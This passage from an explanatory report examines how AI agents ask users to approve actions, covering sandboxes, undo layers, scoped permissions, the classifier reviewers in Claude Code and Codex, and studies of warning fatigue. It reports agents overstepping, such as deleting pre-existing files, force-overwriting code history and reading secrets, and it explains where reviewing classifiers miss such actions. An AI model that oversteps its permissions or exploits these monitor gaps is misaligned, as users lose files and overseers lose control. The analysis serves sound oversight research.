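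A later change at one hospital better separates the effect of the number of alerts from the effect of their design. In 2016 Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston stopped showing the mildest of its three grades of drug-interaction alert, which halved the number that interrupted clinicians. Clinicians then accepted 12.7% of the most severe alerts, up from 9.1%, and 9.2% of the moderate ones, up from 6.9%. Fewer interruptions helped, but clinicians still overrode nearly nine in ten of the most severe alerts.

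Sorting also works only if the top grade contains real emergencies. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that another hospital's software classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. A single pair of blood thinners caused about half the alerts, and the software raised many false alarms because it ignored facts about the patient. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the prescribers had probably been right. If an agent labeled every deletion "high risk", its users would likewise learn to dismiss the warning.

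### Making the action safe enough not to ask

Confirmation requests are safest to drop for actions that can't do much harm. An agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, can work without asking because the worst it can do is damage what the sandbox contains.

It is hard to decide where to draw a sandbox's boundary. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox fitted the work badly. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tasks such as running tests or building a program. The software then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers encouraged people to turn the sandbox off. Other sandboxes included the things the user wanted to protect. Confining the manager's agent to the shared folder would keep it out of her email but would not protect the 214 files, which are in that folder.

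Agents can ask less often when their changes are easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes or deletes something, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone, while the agent continues working with the altered version. At the end, the user gets a list of everything that changed and decides whether to make it permanent. YoloFS also saves the state after each command and shows the agent which files the command affected, so the agent can reverse its own mistakes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system still asks before the agent opens protected files such as login keys.

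YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for checking code style also deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten of the projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three, but the user could still restore the originals. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way.

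A program, not a person, answered the requests in these tests, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The count of 0.4 also leaves out the final review, which is another confirmation request and possibly a very long one. In one of the three cases the agent missed, a script had deleted the source code folder, and the agent judged this to be part of the job. A tired user might well agree. Still, even a user who approves the list carelessly has had a chance to see the real effects and stop a deletion before it is final.

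Undo helps little when an action has effects beyond the computer, because a sent email or a public post is hard to take back. For actions that can be reversed for a short time, Yan suggests a countdown during which the user can cancel but doesn't have to approve.

### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

Designers can combine these ideas by deciding which kinds of action need the user's confirmation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such scheme. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because programmers can review them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. A second model checks everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

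This removes many requests with little downside, but both exempt groups contain some dangerous actions. Reading can expose passwords, and leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. Version control skips files that the user has set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones, and it can't restore work that the user hasn't yet saved to it. In some of the reports, agents with free access to a project overwrote files containing login details or threw away unsaved work.

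The type of command is therefore a poor guide to the stakes. A deletion may remove a temporary file or the only copy of a contract. To sort actions well, a designer needs to know what each action affects, whether a copy of it exists, and who else depends on it. For the manager's folder, the useful distinction is between files the agent created that afternoon and files that were there before.

### Reusing an approval within limits

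An agent can also avoid asking the same thing twice. The usual way is an "Always Allow" button, but in *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of their 16 participants used it simply to get rid of requests, and only 3 said they read requests carefully. The button can also grant very broad permission. If someone chooses "Always Allow" when an agent asks to search the sales folder for a price list, the agent may later use the same tool to search the whole home directory.

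The ConLeash system attaches limits to each approval. It describes an action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. A user approving a search can allow it for that file only or for the surrounding folder. Later searches within those limits run without another request, but an action that exceeds them in any of the four respects triggers a new one.

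The 16 participants tried both ConLeash and ordinary buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's actions ran under an earlier approval. People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting permission was unlimited. This suggests many people want to stop answering the same question but hesitate to give the agent unlimited permission.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had already approved, while "Always Allow" caught none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the study used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to count these actions, and many of them may have been harmless. But it shows how much an unlimited permission can allow without anyone noticing.

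Software can go further and predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their decisions. It matched their choices 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% counting only high-confidence predictions. But the participants often gave too much permission or too little, and a system trained to match people's decisions would also learn their mistakes, such as approving every request.

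### A test of standing rules

Standing rules avoid that problem in principle, because people decide what to allow when they have time to think. Yan tested them in August 2026 using the simulated day of 18 actions, in which the agent handled email, arranged an airport trip and finished the travel plans. The seven cases of overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages.

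One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model passed on, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Actions outside these categories, such as adding the trip to a calendar, ran automatically. All the requests described the action in the same plain language.

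| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules cut the number of requests by about 40%, but they blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed nearly all the required actions in every group. The rules didn't reliably save time because people had to set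 them first, though the setup time would matter less in a longer session.

The main reason is that people mostly declined to make rules. The 35 participants each made a choice for four categories, and of those 140 choices, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the participants as requests, and they approved 133.

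That 66.8% and the 40.3% for people who approved every action cover different cases, so the gap between them doesn't show that making rules caused people to say Yes. People who approved every action answered all seven requests about overreach, while people with standing rules answered only those they had marked "ask". Someone determined to keep an agent out of her messages would probably choose "never", so her refusal wouldn't be counted in the 66.8%. The people left to answer that request may have been more willing to say Yes from the start.

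A fairer comparison counts every overreaching action, whether or not anyone saw it. Under standing rules, 148 of 245 such actions (60.4%) ran, compared with 96 of 238 (40.3%) when people had to approve each one. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because even if people would have refused all 46 actions that their rules settled in advance, they would still have approved 133 of 245 (54.3%).

The groups weren't fully random, because Yan recruited extra people after the first round only for the standing-rules group. Among people recruited in the first round, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had set rules. It's unknown why people approved more. They may have felt that they had already been careful by choosing "ask", but the experiment can't test that.

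Some of these approvals may also have been reasonable. Among people asked about every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Other approvals look more like lapses. People with standing rules got 56 requests for things they had earlier said an assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them.

The most useful comparison for the claim that fewer requests get better answers is between per-action approval and automated review, without standing rules. Both groups saw the same seven cases of overreach, so the selection problem doesn't arise. Automated review cut the requests from 18 to 10, seven of which concerned overreach, a far higher share than the 13% in the invented example. If needless requests had been using up people's attention, the automated-review group should have refused more. It approved slightly more, 46.1%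 against 40.3%, though Yan did not test the difference for significance. People in that group spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, but that may only mean that the harder cases took longer.

This doesn't refute the attention argument, because 18 requests in a few minutes is a light load and nothing real was at stake. Someone on her hundredth request of the day may behave very differently. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that fewer requests alone lead to better answers. Together with the small gain in Boston, it suggests that designers should drop a request only if the action is safe without it, and should not count on better judgement on later requests to make up for dangerous actions that now run without review.

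Yan points out that an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, even though it looks like a cautious middle choice. Every private-data action in the experiment was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without stopping any required work, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". In other categories, however, "never" rules were broad enough to block 11 required actions. Yan proposes showing people examples of what each rule would cover before they choose, and offering narrower rules once a pattern appears, such as allowing messages to one colleague but asking about new recipients. The manager might hesitate to ban all deletions, but she could easily decide in advance that the agent may never permanently delete a file that someone else created.

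## The case for automated review of agent actions

A user can write a rule that protects her colleagues' files, but only if she thinks of that danger beforehand. Supporters of automated review want a second model to judge the actions her rules don't cover and refer only a few to her. Unlike a fixed rule, the model can compare each action with what she asked for, and it doesn't get careless after many checks, as a person might.

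Current products also let the reviewing model refuse an action outright. The refusal goes to the agent first, and the agent often finds another way to do the job before a person has to step in.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as a research preview on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a middle option between approving every command and skipping all checks. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An October update to that post said most Claude apps on those plans would have the same default from the following week.

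If the agent proposes to delete the 214 files, Claude Code first looks for a matching permission rule, which usually decides whether the deletion can proceed. In this mode it ignores very broad "allow" rules, such as one that permits any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review. If no rule applies, the deletion goes to the classifier, a model that works separately from the agent.

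The classifier reads the manager's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model makes a second pass, reasoning before it decides. In tests from March, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions by agents that Anthropic staff were using, and the second pass cut that to 0.4%. However, the second pass also raised the share of overreach missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases.

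If the classifier allows an action, it runs without a request to the manager. In this case, the classifier should block the deletion because the files existed before the session. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. It might move the files to an archive folder or ask the manager. She can also approve a retry from a list of recently blocked actions.

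She can also give permission in the conversation, but Anthropic warns that a general remark such as "you can delete things" won't clear the block. She has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, in this case the particular files. Her approval then covers that one deletion unless she says otherwise.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

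### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as changing the reviewer without giving the agent new permissions. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still leaves it off by default.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network access and changes outside the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
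| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions |
| After a block | The agent finds a safer route or asks the user | The agent finds a safer route or asks the user |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then manual approval | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |

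For the manager, the biggest difference is which actions get reviewed. If the shared folder is the agent's workspace, deleting files there doesn't cross the sandbox boundary, so Codex could delete all 214 files without a review or a confirmation request.

Automated review greatly reduces interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have required 720 stops.

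The snapshot can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

### One dangerous command among many requests

Anthropic's August post also reports the largest direct comparison of people and a classifier. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them in a coding study, but not that the study was about approvals.

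Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would block the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

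| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six. If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and the testers, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is good evidence against asking people to re-approve everything a classifier has already allowed.

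The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Repetition probably wore the testers down, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so testers who had already answered 50 requests may instead have been faster and less careful from the start.

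Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so repetition can't explain most of the failure. If they stayed as fresh as they were at the start, they would still miss far more than the classifier did.

### How far the result reaches

The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. In the browser studies, people took more care when logging in with their own passwords, so the manager might well check her own team's files more carefully. But even if owners caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

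A more serious limit is that the testers saw only an ordinary permission prompt built around a command. No group saw a request that described the damage in plain words, listed the affected files or made refusal the easier choice. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary requests fail badly, but not how well improved ones would work.

The testers also saw the dangerous command in the middle of a run of harmless requests, while a person using auto mode might see it after a block, as the only request of the day. The experiment didn't test that situation, so 13.6% is a poor guide to how people would respond in it.

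The conditions probably favoured the classifier as well. Anthropic describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, and it inserted them into work that hadn't called for them. Real overreach is often harder to recognise because it grows out of the task. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced overwrite of the code's history. An inserted command is less likely to come with such misleading permission.

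Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless actions the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment. The testers approved 86.4% of unsafe actions and auto mode approved 11%, but a reviewer that refused everything would have blocked every unsafe action. The 0.4% false-block rate from March suggests that auto mode blocks few harmless actions, though that figure comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff.

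### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live company database.

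Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

These sessions involved real projects, unlike the experiment, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so cautious developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Or the people who adopted auto mode early may have been better at giving instructions.

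The percentages also can't show which mode is safer per session without the number of sessions that the safety systems flagged in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. The reported rates would then mean 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. The grader was also a model, so if it missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it would undercount the harm that auto mode let through.

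Both of Anthropic's comparisons point the same way, but the experiment is much stronger evidence. It supports replacing routine approval of plain commands, but is weaker evidence that the remaining dangers are small.

### What the classifier still lets through

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that a classifier is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he objected to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode would have failed to stop. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

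By the experiment's figures, 116 dangerous commands would have run under auto mode and 910 under manual approval. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions for as many to get through as under manual approval. Agents get more done when nobody interrupts them, but Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete only about 25% more code changes. So Willison's objection doesn't make manual approval the safer choice, but it is a reason not to rely on the classifier alone, particularly where a single mistake would be a disaster.

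An independent test found a miss rate far above 11% when the user's instructions were vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 tasks that deliberately left the limits unclear. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of projects without saying whose files it may remove. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went too far and blocked 19 of the 52 that were fine. Codex's reviewer approved 78 of the 84 that went too far.

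These rates come from hard cases and don't describe ordinary use. The failures came largely from limits that nobody had stated. Across the three products tested, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%.

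The manager's folder presents the same problem. She may know that the files of a colleague on leave are off limits, but unless she says so, the classifier can't take that into account. A better classifier won't fully solve this problem, which is a good reason to involve a person.

Sometimes the missing fact is what a command will do, as with the request to run `python3 setup.py`. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Auto mode, which used an OpenAI model as its classifier in this test, failed to prevent harm in 62.7% of the tasks.

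The researchers then replaced its check with their own system, Caper, and kept the same agent and reviewing model. Caper runs each command in an isolated environment, reports what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer rejects them. Harm fell to 6.9%. Caper also blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks, compared with 3.9% for the original check. Both people and classifiers can misjudge a command when they read only its text and don't see what it changes.

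Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, rather than rely on auto mode alone. In March it said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who was already approving every action carefully.

This advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes sense only if the review differs from answering prompts in the middle of other work, and Anthropic offers no measurement of how well people do at such reviews. Teams can set them up in Claude Code, because an "ask" rule still forces a confirmation request in auto mode. For example, a company could require human approval for every change to its live database and let the classifier handle the test suites.

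### Designing the requests that remain

If a classifier handles the routine actions, a person can spend more time on each remaining request. In OpenAI's snapshot, three requests replaced 720. People spent about 8 seconds per request in Yan's experiment, and at that rate 720 requests would take 96 minutes. A user could spend ten minutes on each of the three and still save more than an hour. Ten minutes is enough to open the list of 214 files and ask a colleague about some of them, so the request can include far more detail than a box that appears every few minutes.

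Many of these requests will come after the classifier blocks an action, and the person needs to know why. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent receives only the name of the rule involved, such as "Data Exfiltration". A label like that would help the manager very little. In a useful request, the agent would say that it tried to permanently delete 214 files, that the classifier stopped it because the files existed before the session, and that it could move them to an archive folder instead.

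Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, but the manager still reads them when the agent asks for her approval in conversation. The product could protect her in the same way by taking the number of files, their owners and the reason for the block from its own records rather than from the agent.

A blocked action may be harmless. If one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, then at the error rates Anthropic published in March, the classifier would block about five actions per 1,000, and about four of those blocks would be false alarms. The agent would work around some of these, but a user who keeps finding that blocked actions were harmless may start approving retries without looking.

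People may also trust the classifier too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. A manager who knows that a classifier is running could reasonably assume that it has already stopped anything dangerous, and approve whatever reaches her. Such trust might help explain why Yan's automated-review group approved slightly more overreach than people who saw every action, if the difference wasn't due to chance.

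That assumption would often be wrong, because requests reach people for several reasons. Some follow a block, and others appear because a rule requires a person's answer regardless of the classifier's result. Even with automatic approval on, Claude's browser extension asks before it makes a purchase or shares personal data, according to 9to5Mac. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks because auto mode has paused, and approving the action also turns auto mode back on. Someone who wants the interruptions to stop therefore has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the action.

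Each request should therefore state whether the classifier has reviewed the action and what it decided. But showing that decision first could encourage people to defer to it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to decide before seeing it. For the 214 files, the product could show the manager the list, let her mark the ones she wants to keep, and only then tell her what the classifier decided.

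## Does repetition wear out a good warning?

A request that lists the 214 files and lets the manager mark the ones she wants to keep is far better than a box with a line of code. But she will see the same layout many times. If people stop noticing anything they see often enough, even a well-designed warning will gradually stop working.

### What happens when a warning becomes familiar

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain habituation with a theory from 1970. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The brain automatically compares similar things it sees later with that model and responds less if they match. The person doesn't choose to pay less attention and may not notice doing so. After a rest, the response partly returns because the model fades as other memories do. The response also returns when the warning looks new,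 because it no longer matches the model.

Neuroscientists disagree about why the response weakens. Brain cells may need time to recover after responding, or the brain may respond less to whatever it has predicted. Vance and colleagues review this debate in the appendices to their study and favour a combination of the two. If prediction plays a part, a warning that changes in a predictable way might also wear out.

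In the C-HIP model, habituation weakens the attention stage, whereas habit takes over the behaviour stage. The manager may have a habit of pressing Enter because that has always got the agent moving again, so she could look at a box and still press Enter.

People may approve requests quickly because they are tired or because they have reasoned that the requests are harmless. A tired person responds less to everything, so a rest should help her but a new-looking warning shouldn't help much. A rest won't change a reasoned belief, and a new colour shouldn't either. Any of these causes could explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary both how rested people are and how new the warning looks.

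### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people daily for five working days, at the same time each day, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day, the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. The images included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day.

Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half were polymorphic, and each appeared once a day in each of four variations:

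- with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark
- on a red background
- with a jiggle as it appeared
- with a zoom that made it grow

Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, had already tested twelve variations of polymorphic warnings on 25 people in a scanner. They then tried the four that held attention best on 80 people using their own computers. Mouse movements suggested that people habituated less to these four than to conventional warnings.

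In the five-day experiment, participants looked less at the warnings as the week went on, though polymorphic warnings slowed this habituation. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points during the three seconds on Monday and 7.4 on Friday. Within a day, that number fell by about 0.31 with each repetition of an unchanging warning and by about 0.20 with each repetition of a polymorphic one. Over the whole week the advantage was smaller, with attention to polymorphic warnings falling about a fifth more slowly.

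In the brain scans, activity in regions that process images similarly fell with each repetition. Each day, the participants also saw 20 software images that they had never seen before, so the researchers could separate habituation from general tiredness.

Attention recovered only slightly overnight. The first look at a warning each morning had on average 0.37 more fixations than the last look the day before, which is about the number lost when an unchanging warning was repeated once. By the fifth day, the scans showed no significant recovery. Attention to polymorphic warnings didn't recover any better overnight than attention to the others.

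The people in this experiment lay in a scanner and rated 260 images, which is very different from approving an agent's actions. They didn't have to decide anything that mattered, so the experiment can't show whether people who look less also make worse decisions.

### Three weeks of app warnings

Vance and colleagues studied decisions by building an app store for Android phones and recruiting students to use it for 15 weekdays. Each day the store offered ten apps from one category, and the students had to install three and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

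Four permissions were off limits: charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling web-browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule. They believed the store had nothing to do with the researchers, and that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. One group always saw the same design. The other group saw a different design each time, drawn from 16 variations, half of them animated. The store rotated these in sets of four and switched to a new set every four days.

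| | Same design | Changing design |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 55 | 47 |
| Risky apps refused at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Risky apps refused after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

This is the best evidence that repetition weakens a warning in ordinary use and that changing its appearance helps. The students used their own phones and saw a realistically small number of warnings each day. A break from warnings seemed to help too. After at least a day without them, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app were about 2.2 times as high, although that estimate is quite uncertain.

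Installing a risky app had no bad consequences, so the students may have learned that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the decline, but it doesn't easily explain the gap of 21 percentage points between the two groups, because installing was equally safe for both. The changing design may also have reminded students that somebody cared how they answered. Every student in that group noticed the changes, and a commercial product couldn't count on the same effect.

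The analysis also covers only the risky warnings. In the terms used for agents, it measures the unsafe approval rate but not the legitimate approval rate, so it would not show whether the jiggling and flashing also discouraged students from approving harmless apps.

### Making people look at the words

A polymorphic warning makes people more likely to look at it, but not necessarily at the part that matters. Attractors draw attention to particular words, and the stricter ones disable the risky button until some time has passed or the person has interacted with those words.

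*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several attractors on people the researchers had hired online to review games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which displayed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight. Some people saw "Microsoft" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft". The 2,277 people who reached the dialog each saw it once.

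A separate experiment tested attractors after heavy repetition. Participants spent up to five minutes answering the same dialog as many times as they could. At first only the Yes button worked, and a line of text counted the dialogs they had dismissed. Halfway through, most groups saw that line change to an instruction to press No and finish early. The researchers recorded how many people pressed No the first time the instruction appeared.

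| Design | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed the change at once after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight, with a delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the text | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the text | 60% | 32% | 73% |

With the plain dialog, people were almost as likely to install the fake software as the real software. The attractors reduced installations of the fake software far more than installations of the real software, which is what an agent's designer would want.

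The yellow text did nearly as well as the stricter attractors when people saw it once. After repetition it had almost no benefit, with 15% of people noticing the change compared with 14% for the plain dialog. A designer who tested a bright highlight only on new users would therefore overestimate its value to regular users.

When attractors held back the button, 43% to 73% of people noticed the change at once, depending on the attractor. These rates are three to five times the plain dialog's 14%, so Bravo-Lillo and colleagues are cautious in describing an informed decision as two to three times as likely.

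Delays can also discourage people from granting even harmless requests. In another experiment, a game asked for extra permissions. With the plain dialog, 57% of people granted a harmless request and 51% granted access to all their files. A five-second delay lowered these figures to 36% and 27%, and a ten-second delay to 24% and 19%. The groups with delays had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but there is no sign that waiting ten seconds rather than five helped people tell the requests apart.

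A year later, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the test with different amounts of exposure. Without an attractor, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third under heavier repetition. Some attractors also weakened as exposure increased, but the two that forced people to interact with the text did not. Making people handle the information may therefore work better than making them wait.

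These results come from a single sitting and a very artificial task. The text that people had to notice told them exactly which button to press, while the manager would have to read about 214 files and work out the right answer. People annoyed by an attractor may also have pressed No just because it had become available. The experiments are good evidence that forced interaction gets people to read a line they have learned to ignore, but they can't show how people would respond to forced interaction after a month.

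The effort shrinks with practice. People took a median of 37 seconds to get past their first swipe dialog, but under five seconds once they had learned how. Swiping still added three or four seconds each time, which comes to 10 to 13 minutes in a session where an agent makes 200 requests and less than half a minute in one where it makes seven.

### Spillover from ordinary notifications

People using an agent for the first time may already be habituated to its requests if the requests look like the other pop-ups on their screens. An analysis of 40,191 Android users found that they received an average of 26 notifications a day.

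In their 2019 study of this spillover, Vance and colleagues asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notification showed participants their score, and they had to click to continue. Each person also saw one security warning, which replaced the notification after either the first or fifteenth picture. Those who saw it after the fifteenth had already dismissed 14 harmless notifications but had never seen the warning before.

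Two of the warnings looked much like the score notification. One asked for the user's location, and about 25% of people clicked through it when it came first, compared with about 46% when it came fifteenth. The other asked to install a browser extension, and its rate rose from about 25% to 39%, though that increase only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test. The rate didn't change significantly for two dialogs that looked quite different from the notification, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

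To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People took about as long to respond to the duck whether it appeared first or fifteenth, but their response time for the location warning fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1. Tiredness or general practice at the task should have affected responses to the duck as well.

However, the four warnings differed in content as well as appearance. Very few people agreed to save an unknown program no matter when they were asked, perhaps because it sounded dangerous. Presenting the same warning in two styles would be a cleaner test. A December 2025 paper by Vance and colleagues strengthens the case with two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. They found that spillover shrinks when a warning either looks different from ordinary notifications or requires a different kind of response.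 They also argue that spillover can happen even when people consciously know the difference between a warning and an ordinary notification.

A much larger field experiment suggests that years of clicking through one kind of dialog can affect how people respond to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions. People accepted more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the long text people must accept before using a program. Polite wording, and buttons that showed the decision was voluntary, reduced acceptance. Social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase it.

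Böhme and Köpsell think that licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that looks like one. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment compared versions of a dialog rather than following people as they learned. But it fits the surprising effect of politeness, since a dialog that presents the choice as voluntary looks less like something people have to accept. In an agent's confirmation request, a button labelled "Keep the files" might likewise remind the manager that refusing is a normal answer, though the study didn't test that label.

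### An agent session of several hours

Suppose the manager's agent makes 30 requests between two and five. In the Batman experiment, people's responses to the score notification got faster until about the fourth showing and then levelled off. If her attention declines over the same number of requests, she will have lost much of it within the first half hour, and the request to delete the 214 files could come any time after that.

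A short break might help, but these studies only measured recovery after a day or more. She can expect to be a little more attentive the next morning, though if she works with the agent every day, the overnight break may help less by the end of the week.

In the app store experiment, the students whose warnings never changed had fallen to 55% after about 70 warnings each. If the trend for the changing design continued, students who saw it would reach the same level after roughly 175. At 30 requests an afternoon, the manager would see 70 in less than three days and 175 in six. These figures are only illustrative, because habituation depends on the spacing of warnings as well as their number. But they suggest that for a busy agent, changing the appearance might delay the problem by only a few days.

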